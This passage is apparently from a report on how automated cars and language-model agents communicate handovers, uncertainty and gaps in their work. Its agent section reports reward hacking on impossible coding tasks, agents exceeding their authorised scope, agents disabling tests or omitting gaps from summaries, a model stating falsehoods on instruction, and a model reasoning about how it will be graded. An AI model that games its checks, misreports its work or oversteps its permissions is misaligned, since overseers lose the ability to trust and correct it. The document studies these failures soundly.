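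If the driver doesn't resume control, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that reduces the danger to its occupants and other traffic and can bring the car to a stop. A severe failure can also trigger this manoeuvre. A car approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. It must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before beginning a lane change.

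The minimum time usually quoted for the driver to take back control is ten seconds. Except in a severe failure, the car may not start the minimum risk manoeuvre until its demand that the driver take over has lasted that long. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop. At that speed, a car that must be able to stop before a motorway exit therefore has to begin the demand more than half a kilometre away.

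A car can use a map to warn the driver well before an exit, but if its sensors recognise an obstacle at 200 metres, a car travelling at about 130 km/h will reach it in five and a half seconds. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for avoiding the collision. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, whether or not the driver has responded. It uses the transition demand to ask the driver to take over the journey, but doesn't rely on it alone to prevent a crash.

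These rules have changed several times. According to *UN R157*, a record on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, the original version entered into force on 22 January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A supplement in June 2022 extended the regulation to goods vehicles. The 01 series of amendments, in force since 4 January 2023, raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and added the rules on lane changes and new provisions on the minimum risk manoeuvre.

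A supplement proposed in 2025 and since adopted, according to GlobalAutoRegs, restricts regular lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent a further supplement for a vote in June 2026. It has also drafted another, due for a vote in March 2027, on cars whose drivers may activate the system in more than one territory.

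### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why they varied so much, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
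|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A request the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
| The second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster |

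The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The advantage of sound and vibration is still plausible, since a driver absorbed in a film may not see a new symbol on the dashboard. The effect of practice suggests that drivers in many experiments take over faster than they would in their own cars, because a participant who has just done one takeover is ready for another, while an owner may go months without one.

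Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to motivation, saying that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the controls. They cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which gives average takeover times for the four most common budgets. Subtracting each average from its budget gives the time left after the driver takes over.

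| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The drivers given seven seconds were the slowest to take over, but they had the most time left to deal with the hazard. A designer who only minimised takeover time would choose a three-second budget. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low average takeover time as a goal. They recommend sensors that look further ahead and communication between vehicles, to give drivers more time.

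The average takeover time is also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2 drivers in 100 would then take longer than 7 seconds, and about 3 in 1,000 longer than 10. The curve doesn't apply to drivers who have fallen asleep. They need a car that can stop by itself, because somewhat more time to take over wouldn't be enough.

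### From touching the wheel to driving well

A study may count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane would meet this standard. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with a heavy workload or little time responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest in emergencies.

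To judge the quality of a takeover, researchers look at how hard the driver braked or steered and at the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept its speed and course, and the minimum is the lowest value reached during the takeover. Researchers can also measure how long the driver takes to start steering steadily. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that this took around 35 to 40 seconds, more than ten times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

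This gap helps explain why recommendations for a safe budget are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, one of which described anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, while another described ten seconds as adequate. Either judgement could hold for simple braking in an empty lane but not for merging into heavy traffic. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe budget themselves because they measured neither crashes nor the quality of takeovers.

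### Displaying uncertainty before a request

A car could help drivers prepare to take over by showing how uncertain it is while it is still in control. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a display that showed a schematic face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations. In the simulator, drivers with this display kept a longer time to collision when the automation failed. They also seemed to understand the situation better and rated the automation as more trustworthy, even though the display drew attention to its weaknesses.

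Helldin and colleagues tested a display of seven bars. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but still took over faster. This is a good result, since the display let drivers relax when it was safe to do so.

Kunze and colleagues' own experiment was less encouraging about the drawbacks. Thirty-four people searched for targets on a tablet for 20 minutes while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The experiment varied the fog, which can disrupt a car's sensors. One group saw an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened, and the other group did not. Near the end, a takeover request sounded seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

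| Measure | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in time to first input was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The display improved takeovers but did not clearly make them faster, so a study that measured only takeover time would have missed the benefit. Drivers with the heartbeat display shifted more of their attention to the road when the fog thickened, and they correctly answered more questions about the surrounding traffic.

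However, they reported more effort, and many disliked having to keep checking the display. They completed fewer searches than the other group even in clear weather, and before the request they spent about 12 per cent of the time looking at the heartbeat. Kunze concluded in his thesis that using a visual display lessens the benefits of communicating uncertainty, and he went on to develop a display for peripheral vision.

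The experiment also favoured the display. Each person experienced one failure, which came after 40 seconds of the thickest fog and the fastest heartbeat, so the heartbeat worked as an early warning. If the car had failed in clear weather, with the heartbeat at 50 beats a minute, the display might have reassured drivers just when they needed to look up.

### Warning in stages

A car can give early notice in stages rather than continuously, first telling the driver to prepare and later to take over. For a planned exit, it can count down. Zhang and colleagues mention a study by Politis and colleagues in which the request began a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with about 40 seconds left.

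A countdown requires a reliable prediction of when the automation will reach its limit. When the prediction is less certain, separating the notice from the demand for control can prevent needless takeovers. Suppose traffic data suggest roadworks ahead on 100 occasions, but the works are still there on only 40. If the car demands control 30 seconds ahead every time, drivers take over needlessly 60 times.

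Suppose that the car gives only a notice at 30 seconds, and demands that the driver take over at 12 seconds if its camera recognises warning signs. If the camera identifies all 40 sites and makes two false detections, the car issues 42 demands, of which only two are needless. But drivers have still looked up 58 times for nothing, and may pay less attention to the next notice, as people do after other false alarms. Drivers can tolerate more false notices if each one requires little of them, such as putting down the phone, and if the car tells them when it has ruled the problem out.

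### What the message has to contain

Suppose a tyre is slowly losing air and the car has been steering against the pull. If the car only beeped, the driver would have to work this out while the time left to take over ran down. A useful handover message would have four parts.

| Part | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The right front tyre is losing pressure | The driver searches the road ahead for an obstacle |
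| What the car has already done | It is steering to the left to stay in its lane | The driver lets the wheel return to the centre, and the car drifts right |
| How long remains | 15 seconds until the driver has control | The driver snatches the wheel at once, or finishes an email |
| What is needed | Hold the wheel to the left and slow down gently | The driver brakes hard |

The evidence for these parts is uneven. The China Airlines captain lost the autopilot's correction because he did not know about it, which is a strong reason to report what the car is already doing. The time-budget studies show that drivers adapt to the time they believe they have. On reporting what is wrong, Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating a hazard's location did not speed up takeovers, but they thought such requests might still improve what drivers did next. Telling the driver what to do carries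 a risk, since wrong instructions did more harm than wrong information in the icing experiment. A car that can't determine whether braking or steering is safer should describe the hazard and leave the choice to the driver.

In an emergency, there isn't time to say all four parts. Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, long enough to hear about seven words at two and a half words a second. "Stopped car ahead, braking, take the wheel" covers three of the parts in seven words. The urgency of the sound has to convey the fourth, how little time remains.

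## How language-model agents ask, report obstacles and admit gaps

A car in an emergency has time for about seven words, but software built on a language model can write pages and can often wait for a reply, so it seldom leaves something out for lack of time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model chooses an action, and other software carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the model stops, so one request can lead to dozens of actions that nobody watches.

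Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to remove cancelled orders from the monthly sales report, then goes to a meeting. The agent finds that some customers cancelled only part of an order, and neither the request nor the code makes clear whether to remove those orders. It then tries to run the tests, but its login to the test database fails. When it is done, it writes a summary of its work. At each point the agent has information the developer needs, but it can finish the job without sharing any of it.

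### An ambiguous request

The agent can either ask about the partly cancelled orders or guess. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents recognise that a request is incomplete. It used 500 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which an agent changes a real program's code and automated tests check the result. The language model GPT-4o shortened each report, leaving out details such as error messages. Each agent received either the full report or the short one, and could ask questions of a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that had the full report.

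The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. They told the agent either that it could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral wording) or that asking was critical to success (the strong wording).

| Model | Asked needlessly, neutral wording | Failed to ask, neutral wording | Asked needlessly, strong wording | Failed to ask, strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
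| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Encouraging agents more strongly to ask questions is evidently an unreliable fix. It made Llama ask about almost everything and DeepSeek-v2 ask about almost nothing, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 had fairly low rates of both asking needlessly and failing to ask when it should. The short reports were much vaguer than the full ones, so subtler gaps may be harder to detect. On the other hand, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored for longer before asking would have counted as failing to ask.

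In a separate experiment, the models had to ask questions, and every one then solved significantly more of the short reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate on full reports, and Llama reached 54 per cent. The simulated user was always available and may have been more cooperative than a real one, so the gains would probably be smaller with real users.

The agents also differed in how well they asked questions. Llama averaged 2.6 questions per report, often too general to help, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user was unlikely to know. The two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but both learned nearly the same amount from the answers. In the sales example, the agent should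 first check how the shop's other reports treat partly cancelled orders, and ask only if those reports don't answer the question.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions from Anthropic's usage data for late 2025 and early 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the data, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or a person interrupts it.

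That pattern is encouraging, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that the questions came at the right moments. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent). When people interrupted, it was most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and in some of those cases the agent probably should have asked. These are the developer's own figures, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories.

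### Why training can favour a guess

One explanation for the missing questions is that the usual tests give no credit for them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this idea to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and some errors at this stage are unavoidable. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but developers also want it to score well on tests, which usually give no credit for that answer.

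Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench; Vijayvargiya and colleagues adapted a test derived from it. The SWE-bench score depends only on whether the finished code passes, so an agent that stops to ask about partly cancelled orders would score zero, the same as an agent that submits broken code.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is greater than 0.

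Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays on average when:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t reduces this to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule again, with the loss from abstaining set at 1 − t times the loss from an error.

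Suppose a model can answer 60 of a test's 100 questions correctly and has a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Under ordinary scoring, it averages 70 points if it guesses on those 40 and scores 60 if it abstains. With t at 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points. Guessing produces 30 wrong answers on average, which lowers the average score to −20, while abstaining still scores 60.

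The algebra is sound, but it shows only what a score rewards. It doesn't show how much of a particular model's behaviour comes from optimising for that score, and other causes are possible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on people's preferences can reward confident, detailed answers whether or not they are correct. The formal argument also leaves out ambiguity, which is the problem with the partly cancelled orders. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that if a user asks about phones and means landlines, a reply about mobile phones doesn't fit their definition of an error.

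*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, provides better evidence that training matters. It tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram. Others rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion or concerned events after the model's training. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics problems and deleted everything before the final question. A reply counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, asked for clarification or pointed out what was wrong with the question.

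Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions to almost absent on a medical one. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the versions without it. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the focus of that training. Letting them reason for longer generally made them more accurate on answerable problems but worse at abstaining.

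Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one family of models after each stage of training. The models got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

It's less clear whether the models fail to recognise an unanswerable question or recognise it and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call an inability to reason about uncertainty. But they also saw reasoning models express doubt in their working and then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. If that holds widely, the models are like a helicopter pilot in Tambe's simulator who has detected the tanks but doesn't radio the others. The problem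 should then be easier to fix, because the information is already in the system.

AbstentionBench tested models such as GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all old by 2026 standards. A newer result suggests that the trade-off persists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. This result compares two versions of one developer's model on one type of question, so it doesn't show a general trend.

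### A failed tool or a refused permission

When the test database rejects the agent's login, the agent can try again, report the problem or find a workaround. Trying again makes sense if the network dropped the connection, but not if the password is missing. One acceptable workaround is to build a small database of invented orders and run the tests on that, provided the agent tells the developer what it did. The agent could also switch off the tests that need the database, but then the remaining tests would pass and the work would look finished.

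Joint intentions theory specifies what a teammate should do on finding that a goal is impossible, and Anthropic has tested something close to this by giving models coding problems that have no honest solution. According to *Section 4a*, a web page that reproduces some of the results, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a loophole to make its work appear successful in 45 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 37.5 per cent. When instructed not to, they still did so in 37.5 and 20 per cent of cases respectively. Such problems are presumably rarer in ordinary work, so these rates shouldn't be read as the chance that a typical task ends this way.

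A refused permission differs from a broken tool because a person may have chosen the restriction. If an agent has no access to customers' payment records, reading them through another program would defeat the purpose of the restriction, however useful the data. Developers reported in 2026 that some agents had exceeded their authorised scope. In OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

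Some products enforce a stop so that the agent doesn't have to judge when one is needed. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, Claude Code needs the user's permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the starting folder. Users can turn these requests off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users, so they were apparently still watching. But to interrupt at the right moment they have to notice the problem themselves, which is hard if the agent has switched off a test without telling them.

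### What the final report leaves out

The agent in the example could end with "Cancelled orders no longer appear in the sales report, and all tests pass." Both statements could be literally true. A more useful summary would add that the agent had guessed that partly cancelled orders should still count at their full original value, and that 14 tests did not run because the database login failed. The developer could then correct the guess in a minute. With the shorter summary, the developer might not discover the error until months later, when the accounts don't match.

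Developers now test for such omissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes four tests of diligence, which check whether the model passes on flawed results uncritically, summarises code honestly, investigates lazily or is overconfident. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported.

Two second-hand accounts give Anthropic's own figures from these tests. besthub.dev's *Claude Opus 4.8 Hits Two 0% Honesty Scores in Just 41 Days* puts the rate of misleading answers from flawed data at 40 per cent for Opus 4.5, 25 per cent for Opus 4.7 and zero for Opus 4.8. Data could be flawed because, for example, code records every failed measurement as a zero, which lowers the average. Imun Farmer reports that dishonest reporting in coding sessions was about 5 times lower for Opus 4.8 than for Mythos Preview, and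 nearly 17 times lower than for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A large improvement seems likely, since results improved on several tests. But a score of zero failures is weaker evidence when the test has fewer cases. A model that passes all 100 cases could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass them all about one time in twenty. A ratio such as 17 to 1 also leaves out how often the older model failed, so a user can't tell whether to expect a false report every week or every year.

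The model may also behave differently in real work than in a test. Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its output would be graded. The company thought this had only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching. If a model reports flaws partly because the situation looks like a test of honesty, it might report fewer in routine work.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completed work than previous models. It also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because the model more often followed instructions to say something false when it judged the harm to be low. A company that told its agent to assure customers that every job was finished might therefore see more false reports than the first finding suggests.

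### When questions cost more than they save

An agent could avoid most bad guesses by asking about everything, but each question takes a person's time. By Chow's rule, it should ask only when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time needed to redo the work, exceeds the time needed to answer the question.

Suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure how to treat partly cancelled orders. Redoing the report after a wrong guess would take 40 minutes, and answering a question would take the developer five minutes. Guessing adds an average of 12 minutes of rework, so the agent should ask. If it is 90 per cent sure of the right heading for a column, and changing the heading would take two minutes, guessing adds an average of 12 seconds. The agent should then choose a heading and mention the choice in its summary.

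The error rates from Ambig-SWE show how quickly needless questions can use up the time saved by useful ones. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are incomplete, each failure to ask loses 12 minutes on average, and each stop to ask takes 5 minutes.

| Model and wording | Useful stops | Needless stops | Failures to ask | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 4 | 0 | 16 | 212 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 18 | 19 | 2 | 209 |
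| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 18 | 29 | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 16 | 2 | 4 | 138 |

With the moderate wording, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about nearly every incomplete request but saved almost no time compared with the version that rarely asked. The strong wording did worse. The newer model saved more than an hour because it could distinguish complete from incomplete requests, even though it missed a few more of the incomplete ones. If wrong guesses wasted much more time, all the versions that asked often would do better than the one that rarely asked.

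The calculation leaves out the time an agent might spend idle while waiting for an answer, such as an hour if the developer is in a meeting. Asking before starting avoids this, but the agent may discover the partly cancelled orders only when it reads the data. It could then carry on with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, or make its guess easy to reverse. It should still wait before doing anything it can't undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of its models' actions for business customers and other developers appear irreversible. Always asking before such actions would therefore cause few interruptions, though reversible mistakes could still waste hours.

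People may also stop reading the questions, just as they stop responding to alarms that are mostly false. A developer who approves 30 harmless commands in a row may approve the next one without reading it.

Interruption is a particular problem for proactive programming assistants, which offer unrequested help while someone is working. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a user study of Codellaborator, an experimental assistant that takes account of what the programmer is working on before it sends a notification. The study varied when the assistant offered help and how visible its presence and activity were, because the study's designers expected badly timed offers to harm concentration, memory and mood. An earlier controlled study, *Need Help?* (2024), compared how several versions of a proactive assistant affected productivity and the user's experience. Measuring both makes sense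 because an assistant could speed up coding and still annoy people enough that they turn it off.

### Comparing the remedies

Scoring that rewards calibrated abstention would directly address the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues want to add it to the main tests, including SWE-bench, because a separate honesty test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing. This scoring suits factual questions better than coding jobs. An agent that can finish nine-tenths of the sales report shouldn't have to choose between submitting everything and giving up, so the scoring would need to give credit for the finished parts and for correctly identifying the unfinished ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead rewards the agent's questions. The study analysed 700 incomplete software tasks to find which kinds of missing information most affect success and which questions users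 can answer, then used both findings to train an agent to ask better questions.

Designers can also give the agent an action for requesting help, alongside its actions for editing files and running commands. The KnowNo robot had such an action and used conformal prediction to decide when to take it. Language-model agents could already ask under the neutral wording in Ambig-SWE, but three of the six models went ahead without asking at least 81 per cent of the time. An agent needs the action to stop cleanly and resume later, but a model that has learned to continue without asking may seldom choose it.

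A required status report makes it harder for an agent to leave out gaps in its work. The agent would have to list the assumptions it made, the checks it ran, the checks it couldn't run and the permissions it lacked. The form should include "finished but not tested" as an outcome, because offering only success and failure would hide the most common kind of gap. But the same model fills in the form, so it may write "none" under assumptions because it didn't recognise that its treatment of partly cancelled orders was one.

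Software can check some of these entries against the log of what the agent did. If the agent reports that all tests passed but the log shows that 14 never ran, a simple program can flag the contradiction. It is better still for the program to write that part of the report from the log, so the developer doesn't depend on the agent's account. A second language model can check claims that need interpretation, but it will also make mistakes. The model that judged replies in AbstentionBench agreed with human judges only 88 per cent of the time on the fairly simple question of whether a reply was an abstention. Training an agent against such a checker is also risky, because the agent may learn to satisfy the checker instead of reporting accurately.

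These checks would catch the missing tests but probably not the guess about the orders, because no log entry contradicts it. The developer would learn about the guess only if the agent disclosed it, or if a colleague read the changed code and knew that customers sometimes cancel part of an order.

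## Testing whether the communication helps the human and machine together

Even if a coding agent's status report lists every test that didn't run, it helps only if the developer reads and acts on it. The same is true of alarms. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes clinicians' experience with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient's score reached the threshold, an alert appeared and the nurse had to acknowledge it. One clinician doubted that a more accurate predictor "would change anything", because the staff were already unsure how the existing one worked.

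An alert can fail at several points between the software and the patient. Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of emergencies. Staff notice 90 per cent of its alerts, understand 80 per cent of those they notice, and give the right treatment in time for 70 per cent of those they understand. They therefore give the right treatment in time in 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 48 per cent, of emergencies. Raising detection to 99 per cent would increase this only to 50 per cent, while clearer messages that raised understanding to 95 per cent would increase it to 57 per cent. If staff already treated 48 per cent correctly and in time when they watched the patients themselves, and now wait for alerts, the original monitor has not improved on that rate.

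### What to measure

A test should therefore record whether people detect the problem, how soon they respond and whether they intervene correctly. It should also measure their workload and their performance on other tasks, since an alert can improve one task by taking attention from another. When the automation fails, it should measure how long people take to get the process back under control.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the automation's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A single accuracy score can't measure this. Suppose a system gives 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. An operator who accepts all of them makes 90 correct decisions. An operator who accepts 82 of the right ones and rejects 8 of the wrong ones also makes 90 correct decisions. The second operator is much safer if accepting a wrong recommendation is far more dangerous than rejecting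 a right one.

People's impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may not hold today, but the developers' mistake is a good reason to time people's work instead of relying on their estimates.

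In *State of science*, Roberts, Webster and colleagues (2021) recommend combining self-reports with observers' ratings, responses to planned events and automatic recordings. They also warn that researchers developed most measures of teamwork for all-human teams.

### Drone teams with a machine as pilot

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) used several of these measures on teams of three that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator planned the route, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer set the camera. For each target, the navigator had to give the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to report when the photograph was good. They communicated only by typed messages.

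A team member pushes information by sending it before anyone asks, and pulls it by asking for it. For example, the pilot pushes by writing "I am at 2,500 feet now" as the drone nears a target, while the photographer pulls by asking for the height. In an earlier experiment in the same project, a typed message waited 10.5 seconds on average before the recipient opened it. At that rate, a question and its answer involve 21 seconds of waiting, and a pushed message involves 10.5. But to push well, the pilot has to know what the photographer needs and when.

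The machine pilot was a program built on ACT-R, a framework that simulates human memory and reasoning. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it had trouble with the many ways people phrase things. The researchers therefore gave its teammates templates for their messages. They compared the program with a novice human pilot and with an experimenter acting as pilot, who followed a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right time. Each condition had ten teams, and each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

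| Average result | Machine pilot | Novice human pilot | Experienced human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency score at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams with the machine and teams with the novice did not differ statistically significantly in score, and Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the machine performed as well as all-human teams over whole missions. But teams with the machine took longer to get a good photograph at each target, and their scores fell between the first mission and the last, while teams with the experienced pilot improved.

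In four of the machine's 50 missions, technical faults stopped it from interacting with its teammates, even when they sent well-structured messages on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for judging how well the machine communicates when it works. For an operator, though, a pilot that stops answering in 8 per cent of missions is a serious problem, and the averages leave out most of the effect of these failures.

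Cooke and colleagues describe the teams with the machine as pulling information (asking for it) more than pushing it (sending it unasked). Their counts only partly support this. These teams sent fewer status updates and repeated more requests, but they also made fewer inquiries about each other's status, about 5.5 in the first mission compared with 14.2 for teams with a novice. They seem to have pushed and pulled less information. By the fifth mission, inquiries had fallen to 7.4 in the teams with a novice, but were still at 5.8 in the teams with the machine. A fall in inquiries can mean that teammates have learned to send information unasked, and the teams with the machine showed no such fall.

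The experienced pilot's success suggests that one member who pushes and pulls at the right moments can improve a whole team. But this pilot, who was also the experimenter, had the highest individual score, so flying skill could also explain the result. A fairer test of communication would use equally skilled pilots and vary only what they told their teammates.

### When a person plays the machine

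In the Wizard of Oz method, a person poses as the machine so that researchers can study communication that software can't yet manage. Cooke argues in *Cooke Keynote* that this lets concerns about teamwork drive the development of the technology. Researchers can find out what the machine should communicate before anyone builds it.

Cooke and colleagues had used a human pilot in this way before they tested the program. Twenty teams completed the experiment. Half believed their pilot was a computer and half believed the pilot was a person at another site, but all the pilots were people. The average scores were almost identical, at 256 and 259. People who believed they had a computer pilot rated it more highly as a team member. Their teams made 696 suggestions, compared with 511 in the other teams. The researchers interpreted this as a greater need to control a machine, but that is only a possibility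 because the overall difference was not statistically significant.

The deception may not have worked, either. When the researchers later asked the people who had been told about a computer whether they had ever suspected a human pilot, 90 per cent said yes, though the question itself may have given them the idea.

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues also had a person play the machine. When conditions deteriorated, people pushed more information to their human teammates and trusted them more, but pushed less to the supposed AI and trusted it less. If this holds for real machines, people could give a machine less information as conditions worsen, which is when it needs the most. But a human stand-in may be able to work out what a hurried teammate meant, while the program in the drone experiment needed templates.

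### Showing what an agent is doing and why

A system can also push information through a permanent display instead of messages. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts what such a display should show into three levels. For the ground vehicle whose bridge is missing, they would look like this:

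1. What the agent is doing: the vehicle is turning back to take the other crossing.
2. Why: the bridge is missing, and this is the shortest remaining route.
3. What it expects: arrival 16 minutes late, give or take 4, if the other crossing is open.

Mercado and colleagues tested the levels of transparency in 2016 with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it had not considered some information. People chose better plans and trusted the agent more as the display added levels. Their workload and response times did not increase, although earlier studies had found that transparency increased both.

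Too much explanation can make people do worse. In another 2016 experiment, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy while an agent suggested route changes, about a third of them wrong. People who could see the agent's reasoning accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who couldn't. A third group saw even more detail and did worse than the group that saw the reasoning in less detail.

In 2022, Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. They found a promising overall effect on performance and on people's awareness of the situation, without added workload, when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. But the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display fitted into the main screen. Poor fit was the problem with the heartbeat display, which drivers had to keep checking.

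### From interviews to test scenarios

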